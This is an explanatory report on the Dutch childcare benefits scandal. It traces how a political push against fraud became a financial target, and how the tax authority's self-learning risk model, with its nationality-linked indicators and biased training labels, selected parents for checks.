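# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case of institutionally misspecified objectives

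## How Dutch childcare benefit worked and what went wrong

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) involved parents who received childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) between 2005 and 2019. The Dutch tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, wrongly treated large numbers of them as fraudsters, many over a small administrative mistake, and reclaimed the benefit in full. The debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros. The commonly cited figure is about 26,000 parents, but the number of victims remains in dispute. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and in late 2026 the state was still settling compensation.

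From April 2013 Toeslagen also used a self-learning computer model to select applications for staff to check, which is why people often cite the affair as a warning about algorithms. But before it introduced the model, the organisation already had a strict law to apply, processed applications in bulk and faced growing political demand to catch fraud. An objective is *misspecified* when a system pursues it successfully but it differs from what the people behind the system wanted, or should have wanted. A government department can have such an objective before it uses any software, and can then build it into its software.

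### Who receives the benefit, and how much

Through childcare benefit, the state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, which can be a nursery, after-school care or a childminder. All parents in the household must work, study or follow a civic integration course, and applicants without Dutch nationality need lawful residence. The benefit covers at most 230 hours a month per child. About 621,000 households receive it, according to the explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 9 september 2025 tot wijziging van het Besluit kinderopvangtoeslag* (2025), the decree that sets the rates for 2026.

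How much a family gets depends on its income. Under the 2026 rates, parents with a household income of up to €56,412 receive 96% of the cost, up to a maximum hourly price (€11.23 for a nursery). Above that income the share falls in small steps, to 36.5% for a first child once income passes roughly €165,000. In an example from the explanatory note, a family pays €26,386 a year for two children who each spend two days a week at a nursery that charges slightly more than the maximum price. On a low income the family receives €24,666 back, leaving €1,720 to pay itself, while on a high income it receives €16,509.

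The poorer family therefore has to repay about €8,000 more if the state reclaims the benefit, and has far less money to repay it with. For a household on €30,000, one year of benefit in this example equals more than four fifths of a year's income. The percentages were different in the years of the scandal, but the benefit has depended on income since it began.

Most recipients of childcare benefit are not poor. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the inquiry report of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, notes that 71% of households with childcare benefit receive none of the three other national benefits (for rent, health insurance and the general costs of children) because their incomes are too high. Another 9%, the households with the lowest incomes, receive all four. A repayment demand that would annoy a higher-income family can ruin one of these households.

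### Paying first and checking later

The designers of the system wanted parents to have the money when the nursery's bill arrived. A parent therefore applies with an estimate of the coming year's income and hours of care, and Toeslagen starts paying within eight weeks, before it can check the facts. If a later check shows that the parent received too much, Toeslagen reclaims the difference. Paying first and checking later was a political choice, as the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) pointed out in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its 2020 investigation into how Toeslagen used applicants' nationality.

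Parents receive the benefit in twelve monthly advances, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Jaarrapportage 2025*. (The department, now called Dienst Toeslagen, left the tax authority on 1 January 2021.) During the year, parents have to report changes, such as a new job or an extra day at the nursery. After the year ends, Toeslagen compares the advances with the final data and determines how much the parent was entitled to. The parent then receives any shortfall or repays any excess.

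The amount a family must repay is usually modest. Suppose the family with two children expected an income of €56,000 but earned €66,000. Its rate drops from 96% for both children to 91.6% for the first and 95.2% for the second, and it owes about €670 at settlement. If Toeslagen instead decides that the family had no right to the benefit that year, the family owes €24,666. Until October 2019, Toeslagen read the law as an all-or-nothing rule, under which failing a single condition could have that effect. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer during the 2025–2026 session, the government acknowledged that the requirement to work is still all-or-nothing and that childcare advances are larger than those of the other benefits.

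Debts to Toeslagen were thus a normal result of the system, and few of them involved fraud. In March 2013 people owed the department €1.2 billion across all benefits. The state secretary for Finance told parliament that fraud or improper use accounted for about 8% of this, a little over €95 million. The rest was ordinary repayments, for instance from people who had misjudged their income. The Tweede Kamer inquiry of 2024, which repeats these figures, cautions that the 8% is only an indication because nobody kept systematic statistics on benefit fraud.

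The department now tries to keep the debts small. Childcare providers have had to send it monthly data since 2022, and since 2024 it has adjusted advances during the year when an overpayment seems likely, according to a newsletter for providers (Dienst Toeslagen, 2026). But in *Stand van de uitvoering 2026*, Dienst Toeslagen (2026) calls reclaims inherent in any system of advances and warns that they are hardest on households with little money to spare. The government plans to replace the benefit in 2029 with a subsidy paid directly to childcare providers, regardless of parents' income.

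### Who made the rules and who applied them

Parents apply for the benefit and must repay it if something is wrong with the application. Nurseries and childminding agencies act as intermediaries between parents and the state. The agencies match families with a childminder and handle the paperwork. Some of them applied for benefit in parents' names without charging parents their legally required share of the cost. When the tax authority discovered this, it demanded repayment from the parents.

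Toeslagen awards, pays, checks and reclaims the benefit. It belongs to the Ministry of Finance, which is also responsible for the *Algemene wet inkomensafhankelijke regelingen* (Awir), the 2005 law on advances and reclaims for all four benefits. A different ministry, Social Affairs and Employment, decides who qualifies for childcare benefit and how to calculate it, and holds the budget. The officials who wrote the conditions therefore did not deal with the parents. A parliamentary committee heard ministers and senior officials under oath. In *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), it counted this split in responsibility among the explanations for years of inaction, but added that none of them could be an excuse.

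Parliament, which passed the Awir and had to supervise the ministers who carried it out, also had a chance to soften the law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let Toeslagen depart from the standard rules in unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that Toeslagen had so many payments to make that it would have to work like a machine, and that exceptions would interfere with this. Members of the lower house considered adding the clause themselves but did not pursue it. The cabinet therefore wanted machine-like execution from the start, years before Toeslagen had a model that could learn.

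A parent who disagreed with a decision could file an objection with Toeslagen, then go to an administrative court, and then appeal to the judicial division of the Council of State, whose rulings were final. The Council had asked for a hardship clause in its role as an adviser, but for years its judges upheld the strict reading of the law.

### From the 2005 law to compensation in 2026

- 2005: The Childcare Act took effect on 1 January and the Awir on 1 September.
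- 2013: News broke that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Fraud control, already a priority since about 2011, became more urgent. The tax authority set up CAF, a team that investigated childcare agencies and other intermediaries suspected of organising fraud. In September the cabinet sent parliament an anti-fraud bill, which became law on 1 January 2014.
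- August 2017: The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"). The report covered a few hundred families whose benefit Toeslagen had stopped and reclaimed, and the Ombudsman judged the approach disproportionately harsh.
- September 2018: The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* brought the affair to the general public.
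- 23 October 2019: The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law.
- November 2019 to March 2020: An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that Toeslagen had worked with an institutional bias against the families in the Ombudsman's case, and then that the problems reached well beyond that case.
- 2020: Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that Toeslagen had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully, and that its use of nationality in the risk model and in fraud investigations was discriminatory.
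- December 2020: The committee behind *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.
- 15 January 2021: The third government of prime minister Mark Rutte resigned.
- February 2024: The committee behind *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") held all three branches of the state responsible and warned that the same thing could happen again.
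- Late 2026: In September the state secretary in charge of compensation warned that the government might miss its target of making every parent entitled to additional compensation an offer by the end of 2027, as reported in Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). On 25 November a court in The Hague published a ruling that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, put questions to the government about it a week later.

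These inquiries had different assignments, which affects how much each can explain. The 2020 committee had to establish what ministers and top officials knew between 2013 and November 2019. Its remit excluded blacklists, risk profiles and parliament's own role. The data protection authority examined the risk model, but only for its use of nationality in childcare benefit. The 2024 inquiry went back thirty years and examined why the affair could happen, including the role of the risk model and the conduct of members of parliament. Critics thought Donner's committee was too gentle on the Council of State, the court where Donner had been vice-president.

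### Five terms from automated decision-making

An *objective* is what a system or the people who run it are trying to achieve. For childcare benefit, the objective might be that every parent receives the amount the law grants and nobody obtains money by deceit.

No department can directly observe whether it is meeting its objective across hundreds of thousands of households, so it relies on a *proxy*, a measure it hopes will move with the objective. The number of euros reclaimed is one such proxy, but the figures from 2013 suggest it is a poor one for fraud prevented. More than nine in ten of the euros then outstanding came from ordinary settlement, so Toeslagen could have reclaimed much more without catching many more fraudsters.

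A *label* is the recorded answer from which a model learns. Toeslagen's model learned from past applications labelled "correct" or "incorrect". These labels did not distinguish a parent who misjudged the number of nursery hours from one who forged the nursery's invoice, because both had submitted an incorrect application. The difference matters a great deal in law and in ordinary speech. The Tweede Kamer inquiry of 2024 used "fraud" only for deliberate misuse, and found that Dutch benefits policy had never had a fixed definition of the term.

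A *false positive* is an honest parent whom a check wrongly flags and officials treat as a suspect. The harm depends on what officials do next. If they ask for the childcare contract, read it and close the file, the parent loses an afternoon. If Toeslagen stops the payments before asking, the parent may lose the nursery place, and then the job that depended on it.

A *feedback channel* is a route by which reports of errors reach someone who is able and obliged to change the system. A parent's letter of objection can be the first step. If the official who reads it agrees, that parent gets the money back. For later parents to benefit, the official must also report the mistake to whoever sets the selection criteria or repayment rules, and that person must be obliged to act on it.

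## How a political demand for less fraud became a financial target

In the first years of childcare benefit, politicians mainly wanted Toeslagen, the benefits department, to pay on time. Cabinet and parliament had rushed the benefits into operation because a new health insurance system depended on one of them. Until 2011 the department's computers could not check applications before payment, so staff checked them afterwards, sometimes five years later. The Court of Audit, which examines government spending, was unsure whether 11% of childcare advances for 2006 were lawful, according to *Schriftelijke verklaring van G.H. Blankestijn* (2020), a written statement to a parliamentary committee by Blankestijn, who ran Toeslagen from 2011 to 2018.

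### The turn to fraud, 2010 to 2012

Mark Rutte's first cabinet combined his right-wing liberal party, the VVD, with the Christian Democratic CDA, and relied on the anti-immigration PVV for its majority. Its coalition agreement of October 2010 took a harder line on fraud, promising to reclaim wrongly paid social security "regardless of the size of the fraud". The agreement also deeply cut the tax authority's budget.

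Frans Weekers (VVD) became state secretary for Finance, the politician in charge of the tax authority. His briefing papers called childcare benefit a "problem child" because spending exceeded the budget and officials thought care by childminders was especially open to fraud. Weekers told the Tweede Kamer inquiry of 2020 that the country had been in its worst economic crisis since the 1930s, and that the cabinet had to make up for every cent paid to the wrong people by cutting something else.

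In April 2011 the cabinet wondered in a policy paper whether service to applicants had gone too far. In May it announced fines of up to 100% of the amount defrauded. A separate law raised penalties across social security from January 2013. Lodewijk Asscher of the Labour party (PvdA) had become minister of Social Affairs two months before that law took effect. He later testified that it was so strict that officials treated people who had made a mistake as fraudsters, and that the legislature soon had to change it.

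By then Labour had replaced the CDA in government, but fraud policy stayed the same. Rutte told the committee that the VVD, the CDA and Labour did not differ on this, since all three wanted a decent safety net and wanted the money to reach only people entitled to it. Weekers recalled that Nijboer, a Labour member of parliament, had called fraud poison for social provision and a threat to public support for the welfare state. People on the left who wanted to protect benefits had their own reason to be tough on fraud.

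In November 2010 the lower house adopted a motion by De Mos, a PVV member, that asked the cabinet to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp (VVD), Asscher's predecessor, replied that applicants were responsible for their own applications and that a parent who felt cheated could sue the agency. De Appelbloesem, the agency that had prompted the motion, had by then been bankrupt for half a year. Members discussed fraud policy when they debated childcare again in May 2011, but nobody returned to the motion.

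### The "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013

This policy became an emergency after RTL Nieuws reported in the spring of 2013 that a gang was collecting Dutch rent and health insurance benefits through people from Bulgaria. The case did not involve childcare benefit. The gang brought people to the Netherlands and registered them at an address. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, it then obtained a citizen service number for each of them, opened a bank account, applied for benefits in their names and kept the proceeds, while they got some cash and a trip home. Toeslagen paid benefits before checking applications, so the Bulgarians had left by the time anyone checked.

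Over about six years, some 800 people received roughly €4 million in this way, while Toeslagen paid out around €12 billion a year. The sum was small, but the method was simple and now widely known from the news. To repeat it with childcare benefit, a gang would also have needed a registered nursery or childminder.

Weekers survived a motion of no confidence with the votes of the two coalition parties and two small Christian parties. On 10 May he announced more checks before payment, especially for applicants new to the tax authority, and warned parliament that honest people might have to wait longer for their money. In June he addressed several hundred Toeslagen employees. "For me enough is enough," he told them, adding that they had probably felt that way for longer. Blankestijn wrote that no second case like this was allowed to surface, and that every employee felt the pressure.

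Senior tax officials had meanwhile set up a special management team for fraud. In August it created CAF, which investigated intermediaries. According to the minutes of its first meeting, the management team predicted that the good would suffer with the bad. The officials wanted to prevent this as far as possible, but did not record how.

Weekers had already nearly lost his job because his department paid benefits too easily when a new rule of one bank account per applicant delayed payments to a large group of people. He resigned over the delays in January 2014, after a long debate in parliament. Eric Wiebes (VVD) took over the department after both controversies.

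The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry concluded that members of parliament and journalists had both helped make fraud policy harsher, and that one-sided images had dominated their exchanges. After the Bulgarian case, RTL Nieuws ran another series on benefit fraud in April 2015, and parliament reacted again. Three years later, the broadcaster helped expose what the fraud policy had done to parents.

### The prime minister's committee

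On 14 June 2013 the cabinet decided to set up a ministerial committee on fraud, as Ivo Opstelten (VVD), the minister of Security and Justice, had proposed. Rutte chaired it. The other members were Asscher, Opstelten, Weekers and the ministers responsible for the interior, economic affairs, education, health and housing. Counting Rutte, six members were from the VVD and three from Labour. Rutte's officials advised him to press his colleagues hard, since "everything possible" had to be done to limit fraud.

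The committee met eleven times between September 2013 and June 2015, once only as a formality. The dates come from *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020), a Socialist Party member's written questions with answers from the state secretary then responsible for benefits. The ministers dealt mostly with matters that crossed departments, such as data sharing and identity fraud. They agreed that the state should fight fraud with every legal means, not just criminal law, that citizens were responsible for using benefits correctly, and that a business case should support each new measure. They also wanted wider use of risk profiles, and one programme was called "shut off and take away".

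The ministers discussed restraint. The first draft of their letter to parliament in autumn 2013 was harsher than the final one. In the final letter, they distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, promised proportionate action and wrote that government should start from trust. By then Toeslagen's own campaign was well under way. The 2020 committee concluded that the ministers had hardly any influence on it, and Rutte testified that they never discussed CAF cases. He accepted, however, that their emphasis on fraud may have given officials the feeling they could cross a line.

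I do not think this clears the ministers, and neither did the 2020 committee, which found that Rutte, Asscher, Weekers and Wiebes had all helped to initiate a hard approach. The letter, with its careful distinctions, went to parliament, while the staff of Toeslagen had heard Weekers's speech in June and would soon be given a financial target.

### Extra checks that had to pay for themselves

Checking applications before payment takes people and software, and the tax authority (the Belastingdienst) was supposed to be saving money. Its director-general, Peter Veld, had long preferred to meet demands for savings by raising extra revenue instead of dismissing staff. In May 2013 his counterpart at Social Affairs urged him to draw up a plan for the benefits as well. The Belastingdienst's resulting *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (2013), dated 22 August, covered childcare, rent and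 health insurance benefits.

| € million | 2014 | 2015 | Each year from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cut in benefit spending | 245.6 | 234.6 | 122.8 |
| of which childcare benefit | 124.6 | 120.3 | 62.3 |
| Cost to the tax authority | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Cost to the interior ministry and municipalities | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Net saving | 212.6 | 201.6 | 89.8 |

The saving halves after two years because the planners then stopped counting money that the state would have recovered anyway. If Toeslagen refuses an advance of €100 in 2014, it saves €100 that year. Without the new checks, it would have paid the €100 and discovered the error later. The planners guessed that it would have recovered half of the money in 2016, so from then on they counted only the other half as a gain.

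The childcare figure for 2014 can be calculated from their assumptions. Excluding a separate check on health insurance, they expected to hold back about 233,000 applications a year, a third of them for childcare benefit. They assumed that 40% of the applicants were not entitled to the money. That gives some 31,000 childcare applications at an average of €4,000 each, or about €124 million.

Under the same assumption, officials would hold back roughly 47,000 childcare applications a year even though the applicants were entitled to the benefit. These parents would get their money eventually, but the nursery would still bill them every month. Those flagged by the risk profiles could wait three months, with a possible extension of another three. Those unknown to the tax authority could wait until after the end of the year unless they came forward with proof, a rule the planners summed up in English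 as "No show, no money".

The Belastingdienst assumed that 40% of stops would be justified, and called this conservative. In a trial of risk selection that spring, the share had risen from 30% in April to more than 85% in June, but the new measures were different and larger, so it chose a lower rate. This was prudent for a budget forecast, but a lower rate also meant that more of the applicants held back would be entitled to the benefit. The Belastingdienst also calculated that if only 30% of stops were justified, the plan would still earn €2.80 for every euro spent, even though seven in ten of the people it delayed would have done nothing wrong.

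The costs in the plan are for staff, computers, housing, communication and the work of municipalities. They do not include the cost to a parent who loses a nursery place while waiting, or who borrows to keep it. The staff list has 36 posts at service counters and five on the telephone line, but no post specifically for handling objections.

### From forecast to target

The tax authority guaranteed the forecast savings from its extra fraud checks, which turned the forecast into a target. In March 2020 *Trouw* reported that the tax authority had decided in advance how much fraud control should bring in, and Leijten asked the government for the figures. *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020) describes the arrangement. The ministries that paid for the benefits gave up €33 million a year of their budgets to fund the extra checks,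 and the tax authority would compensate them if the checks saved less than that.

Toeslagen itself monitored a yield of €25 million a year, equal to its own extra costs. This was far below the forecast, so it may have looked easy to reach. Social Affairs' childcare budget provided €16.5 million of the €25 million. Blankestijn used the money to hire about a hundred people, on top of 600 permanent staff, and reported on the yield every four months.

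An example with invented numbers shows how such a figure can mislead. Suppose officials carry out 100 checks, each ends with a parent losing €10,000, and 60 of these decisions are wrong. The recorded yield is €1 million, but the correct yield is €400,000. If the checks cost €500,000 in salaries, the manager can report a profit of €500,000, while the state has lost €100,000, not counting the harm to the 60 families.

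The planners' 40% figure accounted for applicants who passed the check after a delay, but not for honest applicants whom officials wrongly failed. Toeslagen both made the decisions and counted them, so a parent refused over a missing document added to the yield in the same way as a forger.

Unlike in the example, Toeslagen counted towards the yield only advances it had not yet paid, and of those only the part it thought it could never have recovered after paying them. Money reclaimed from parents did not count. The target therefore rewarded stopping payments, and cannot by itself explain the demands for a whole year's benefit that ruined many families. In about 8% of the selected cases, the check showed that the applicant was entitled to more than they had asked for, but Toeslagen did not deduct these increases from the yield. A check in January also yielded more than the same check in October,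 because more unpaid months remained.

Van Huffelen maintained that the financial target was never part of the tax authority's internal management agreements or performance indicators, and that Toeslagen's budget did not depend on the result. The 2020 committee found that Toeslagen's directors used the target to steer the department until 2019. Van Huffelen's own answers support the committee's finding. The number of high-risk cases Toeslagen selected for checks remained modest, at about 33,000, below the lowest estimate in the plan. But in 2015 and again in 2018, the department adjusted that number because it would otherwise have missed the intended yield for one or more benefits.

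The clearest example is from December 2018. On her second working day as director of Toeslagen, Blankestijn's successor, Cleyndert, had to postpone the handling of 1,950 objections by six weeks. An objection was a parent's first chance to show that a decision was wrong. In the last months of the year, the department had assigned the staff who should have handled these objections to extra checks in order to meet what it called the "business case Fraud", a target that did not measure errors.

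Even so, the tax authority expected to fall short that year. The selected applications led to corrections less often than before, and it thought this was partly because earlier checks had already prevented mistakes. An organisation that wanted correct applications would have welcomed this, but the monitoring showed it as a disappointing yield. Civil servants from the ministries involved ended the monitoring in early 2019, but the yearly transfer to fund the checks continued.

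Piet Hein Donner's advisory committee called the arrangement a form of "moral corruption" in March 2020, and Van Huffelen told Leijten that she agreed. She also confirmed that this way of funding the checks was not based on scientific advice. Weekers testified that he knew of the business case but not that managers used it to guide their decisions. He saw nothing wrong with it unless someone treated it as a target, which would make it a perverse incentive. Rutte also thought hard targets unwise, although Opstelten had argued for them. The Tweede Kamer inquiry of 2024 concluded that the promised returns had led organisations to search for extra fraud cases even where there were none.

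### What can be said for the ministers

Organised fraud existed, and paying benefits in advance made it easy. Suspicion of some childminding agencies was also reasonable, because care often took place within families and, as Blankestijn pointed out, parent, childminder and agency could easily collude. In May 2015 the Court of Audit, which had criticised Toeslagen for years, called its approach to fraud a best practice within government. A minister who read that had little reason to suspect something was badly wrong.

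The case for checking earlier is even stronger. Weekers argued that it is not social to give people large advances and then demand them back, and the later history of the affair supports him. The longer a parent receives an advance that is too high, the more they have to repay, so an error found in February does less harm than one found three years later. Ministries are also expected under public finance law to weigh costs against benefits, so writing a business case was ordinary practice, but the promise to make up any shortfall was unusual.

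The ministers did not ask anyone to pursue innocent people either. Weekers testified that he did not know that Toeslagen stopped payments to whole groups of parents before examining them individually, or that the smallest defect in the paperwork could cost a parent a year's benefit. The 2020 committee accepted that he had not known every part of the method, though it noted that he had received signals about disproportionately high repayments. His defence is plausible, but his lack of knowledge was also the difficulty. Ministers asked for less fraud and more checks, and received reports on money saved, from which they could not tell how many of the people refused were honest.

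### How much fraud there was

Nobody had a reliable figure for fraud, and the planners of the business case used expert estimates where they lacked data. The Court of Audit's 11% for 2006 covers payments whose legality the auditors could not establish, whatever the reason, so it cannot serve as an estimate of fraud. Asscher's impression was that 90 to 95% of repayments came from people who had broken no rule and owed money because of how the system worked.

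The tax authority forecast that it would hold back €245.6 million in wrongful payments in 2014 alone, about sixty times what the Bulgarian scheme that prompted the forecast had cost in all its years. Other fraud might account for part of the difference, but the forecast also included ordinary mistakes. In its written explanation of the 2013 anti-fraud bill, the cabinet told parliament that the measures would also stop incorrect applications that were not fraud. Blankestijn later regretted the name "business case Fraud" because the yield came from regular checks on incorrect applications.

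But the plan would save more than it cost only if fraud was common among the people it held back for checks. Across all benefits, the state failed to recover about 10% of the money it tried to reclaim. The planners assumed 50% for the new checks, based on expert estimates, because they expected more fraudsters in this group. At 10%, the same calculation gives a lasting saving of about €25 million a year, against costs of €33 million.

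## How the risk classification model scored applications and whom it selected

The 2013 savings plan could only pay for itself if staff checked applications that were unusually likely to be wrong. Toeslagen could not read every application, so from April 2013 to November 2019 it used the risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit and rent benefit applications to check. It could check the other two benefits well enough without a model, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), Van Huffelen's letter of 26 November explaining the model to parliament.

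The model never awarded or refused a benefit. It produced a ranked list, and staff worked through the top of it.

### The monthly run

Toeslagen set its payments once a month. Its payment system used the latest information about each family to draft a decision stating the benefit for the whole year. If a parent had reported a lower income or an extra day at the nursery, the total went up and the system prepared a larger payment. Before paying, Toeslagen fed all the draft decisions into the model, with some extra data such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. The model gave each draft a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 meant that the application closely resembled earlier ones that staff had found incorrect.

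Scores were mostly low, averaging 0.05, with more than 90% of applications below 0.2. Each month, Toeslagen reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as its staff could handle. In a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), dated 8 December, Van Huffelen added that Toeslagen left out applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked and those where it was already dealing with an objection. An application could therefore be reviewed in a quiet month but not in a busy one, even with the same score.

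Accounts of the cut-off differ. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that staff reviewed the 100 highest scores each month, while Toeslagen stated that it in principle reviewed every score above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. A fixed 100 cannot be right for the whole period, because the ministry later counted about 26,000 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019, or about 370 a month.

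While a new application was under review, the parent received nothing, usually for one month and sometimes for several. A parent who already had the benefit and applied for an increase kept receiving the old amount during the review. The reviewer knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so a high score could not sway their judgement. But the reviewer also could not ask the parent about whatever had looked odd and had to go through the conditions in general. Under the strict rules of the time, each extra document gave the parent another chance to fail. In the design Toeslagen chose for the model's intended successor, the reviewer would know why the application stood out and would tell the parent.

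Toeslagen stopped the model's monthly selection in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to handle a growing pile of objections and complaints. Its management shut the model down for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with European privacy law. Toeslagen completed the required assessment of the privacy risks in March 2021, more than a year after it stopped using the model.

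### How indicators became a score

In its letters, the ministry calls the model "self-learning" but does not name the statistical technique. The best evidence of the model's form is a set of eight scorecards, from March 2016 to April 2019, that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained. A scorecard lists the indicators, divides the possible values of each into groups, and assigns points to each group. The risk score is calculated from an application's total points. On the May 2018 scorecard, nationality was worth either 8 points or −1. Dutch applicants apparently received the 8 and others the −1, so more points would have meant less risk, as in the scorecards that banks use for loans.

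Banks usually derive such cards from logistic regression. If Toeslagen did the same, the calculation looked like this:

*z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*  and  *risk score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Each *x* is an indicator, each *w* its weight, and *b* a starting value. A *z* of −3 gives a score of 0.05, the average that the ministry reported, and a *z* of about 1.4 gives 0.8. If lacking Dutch nationality added 0.5 to *z*, an otherwise average applicant would move from 0.05 to 0.08, still far from review, while an applicant already at 0.73 would move to 0.82. This is consistent with Toeslagen's repeated assurance that nationality alone could never get anyone selected, but nationality could still decide whether an applicant near the cut-off was selected.

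Employees chose the model's candidate indicators. The software then calculated which indicators and threshold values best separated the correct examples from the incorrect ones. Errors might, for instance, be more common when the nursery was over 10 kilometres from home. Nobody had to establish why an indicator was associated with errors. The model was "self-learning" only in the sense that analysts regularly added new examples and recalculated the weights.

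The weights also depended on each other. Two people registered at an address can be a parent and child or two adults without children, and only the second is strange for someone claiming childcare benefit. The number of registrations therefore meant little without the number of children. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that this was why it could not state how much any single indicator had contributed. That answer confuses two calculations. Removing an indicator and recalculating the model does shift the other weights, with results that are hard to predict. But anyone with an old scorecard and the old applications can change one answer, keep the rest the same and see who would no longer be selected.

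It is still not entirely clear who designed the model. According to Van Huffelen's November letter, employees of Toeslagen developed it in 2013. Koemans, a consultant at Deloitte, told a hearing of the Tweede Kamer (2023) that Deloitte's assignment included helping to make the existing model self-learning. In January 2025, two members of the Tweede Kamer were still pressing the government to try one last time to reconstruct how the model had been created.

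Toeslagen had hardly any experience with such models and no data department of its own. It evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the yield while using it, but did not properly examine the model's purpose and what kind of people it selected until late 2019, when Donner's committee asked. A study published by the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2024), records that parliament's 2024 inquiry into fraud policy also found shortcomings in the model.

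### What the indicators measured

*Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, a list the ministry sent to parliament, contains 42 indicators that the model used for childcare benefit between 2014 and 2019. Toeslagen never used them all at once, and it used only eleven of them every year.

Some of the model's indicators were close to the legal conditions. One was whether the child lived with the applicant, and another was whether the child's age suited the type of care. For rent benefit, one indicator was whether the rent was divisible by ten. Rents are rarely round numbers, so a round figure may mean that the tenant guessed instead of copying it from the contract. This seems a sensible way to find mistakes, and it has little to do with who the tenant is.

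Other indicators measured the applicant's circumstances as much as the application. One, which Toeslagen used every year, was the number of hours a month that a parent would have to work to justify the childcare. For couples, it was based on the partner who worked less. The number was therefore low for a couple if one parent had a small part-time job, but high for a single parent who worked full-time, even one who followed the law exactly.

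The parent's own contribution to the nursery bill was often a strong indicator, because staff found more errors among parents who paid little. A small contribution may mean that an agency is illegally waiving the parents' share, but it may also mean that the family has a low income, since the benefit is designed so that poor families pay little.

Several indicators recorded earlier trouble with the authorities: debts to Toeslagen, unpaid health insurance premiums, or a previous decision that the applicant had no right to childcare benefit. Another indicator counted technical faults in the applicant's file in Toeslagen's payment system. Selected childcare applicants had average outstanding debts of €5,588, compared with €599 among all recipients. A debt may be a useful sign that somebody finds the system difficult, but it may also be the result of an earlier review. In that case, a harsh decision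 in one year raised the chance of another review in the next.

The model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which Dutch authorities use to identify people. According to Toeslagen's own privacy assessment, this indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was 2 years among selected childcare applicants and 28 among all recipients, about as old as these records go. The Ministerie van Financiën reported these figures in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, its analysis of the model's results, which it sent to parliament in April 2022. In the accompanying letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the ministry acknowledged that the indicator could be linked to nationality and that it had not explicitly considered this before.

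At least half of the selected applicants had a number no more than about two years old, yet only a fifth of them lacked Dutch nationality. Either the indicator also flagged many Dutch citizens, such as people who had moved to the Netherlands with a Dutch passport, or the recorded dates are unreliable. The indicator was at best a rough measure of what Toeslagen wanted to know.

### Where the labels came from

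The model needed thousands of examples of correct and incorrect applications to learn the difference between them. At first these came mostly from applications that staff had reviewed by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën disclosed in December 2021 that the examples included cases from the forerunner of FSV, the tax authority's register of fraud signals. Staff had checked and corrected these cases, so they were more than suspicions. But people were in the register because someone had suspected them, so they were not a random sample of applicants.

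Once the model was running, Toeslagen added to the training examples the applications that the model had selected and staff had reviewed. It also added reviews of people on its watch list, who for years had every application or change sent to a reviewer. Roughly half of the people in FSV were on this list, and the ministry could not explain why some were and others were not. One person could therefore appear in the training examples many times because of the same suspicion.

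Whether an application counted as "incorrect" depended on the reviewer's instructions. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a missing document or a small unpaid part of the contribution was enough to make an entire application "incorrect". If a parent really used a nursery for 100 hours a month, paid almost all of the bill and was entitled to nearly all of the benefit, a reviewer could still reduce the benefit to nothing, and the model would get another example of an incorrect application. Its predictions could then be accurate only in the narrow sense that it found people whom a strict reviewer was likely to reject.

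Some labels were wrong. Van Huffelen acknowledged that Toeslagen had wrongly lowered benefits when parents did not send documents or when its own staff failed to record them properly. If Toeslagen lost the nursery contract, the file looked the same as that of a parent who never had one. Van Huffelen's letters do not mention analysts correcting a label after a parent won an objection. When Toeslagen began work on a successor model in 2020, it decided that reusing the old examples would be undesirable.

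### Why the ranking could confirm itself

A model trained this way gets new information mainly about the kinds of people it already selects. In an example with invented numbers, 15% of applications are incorrect in each of two groups of parents, A and B. The model's first training examples come from a fraud register, so 20 of the 50 examples from group A are incorrect, compared with 5 of the 50 from group B. The model therefore estimates the risk at 40% for A and 10% for B.

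Toeslagen now reviews 1,000 applications, all from group A, because that group appears riskier. Staff find 150 incorrect ones. The estimate for A falls from 40% to about 16%, which is nearly right. The estimate for B stays at 10% because staff reviewed no applications from that group. Group A still ranks higher, so Toeslagen reviews only group A again next month. The reviewers may have made no mistakes, and a manager who looks at the results will see that they keep finding incorrect applications.

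Strict reviews make the difference larger. If staff reject another 10% of group A's applications for trivial mistakes, the estimate for A rises to about 26%. Parents in group B make the same mistakes, but no reviewer sees them.

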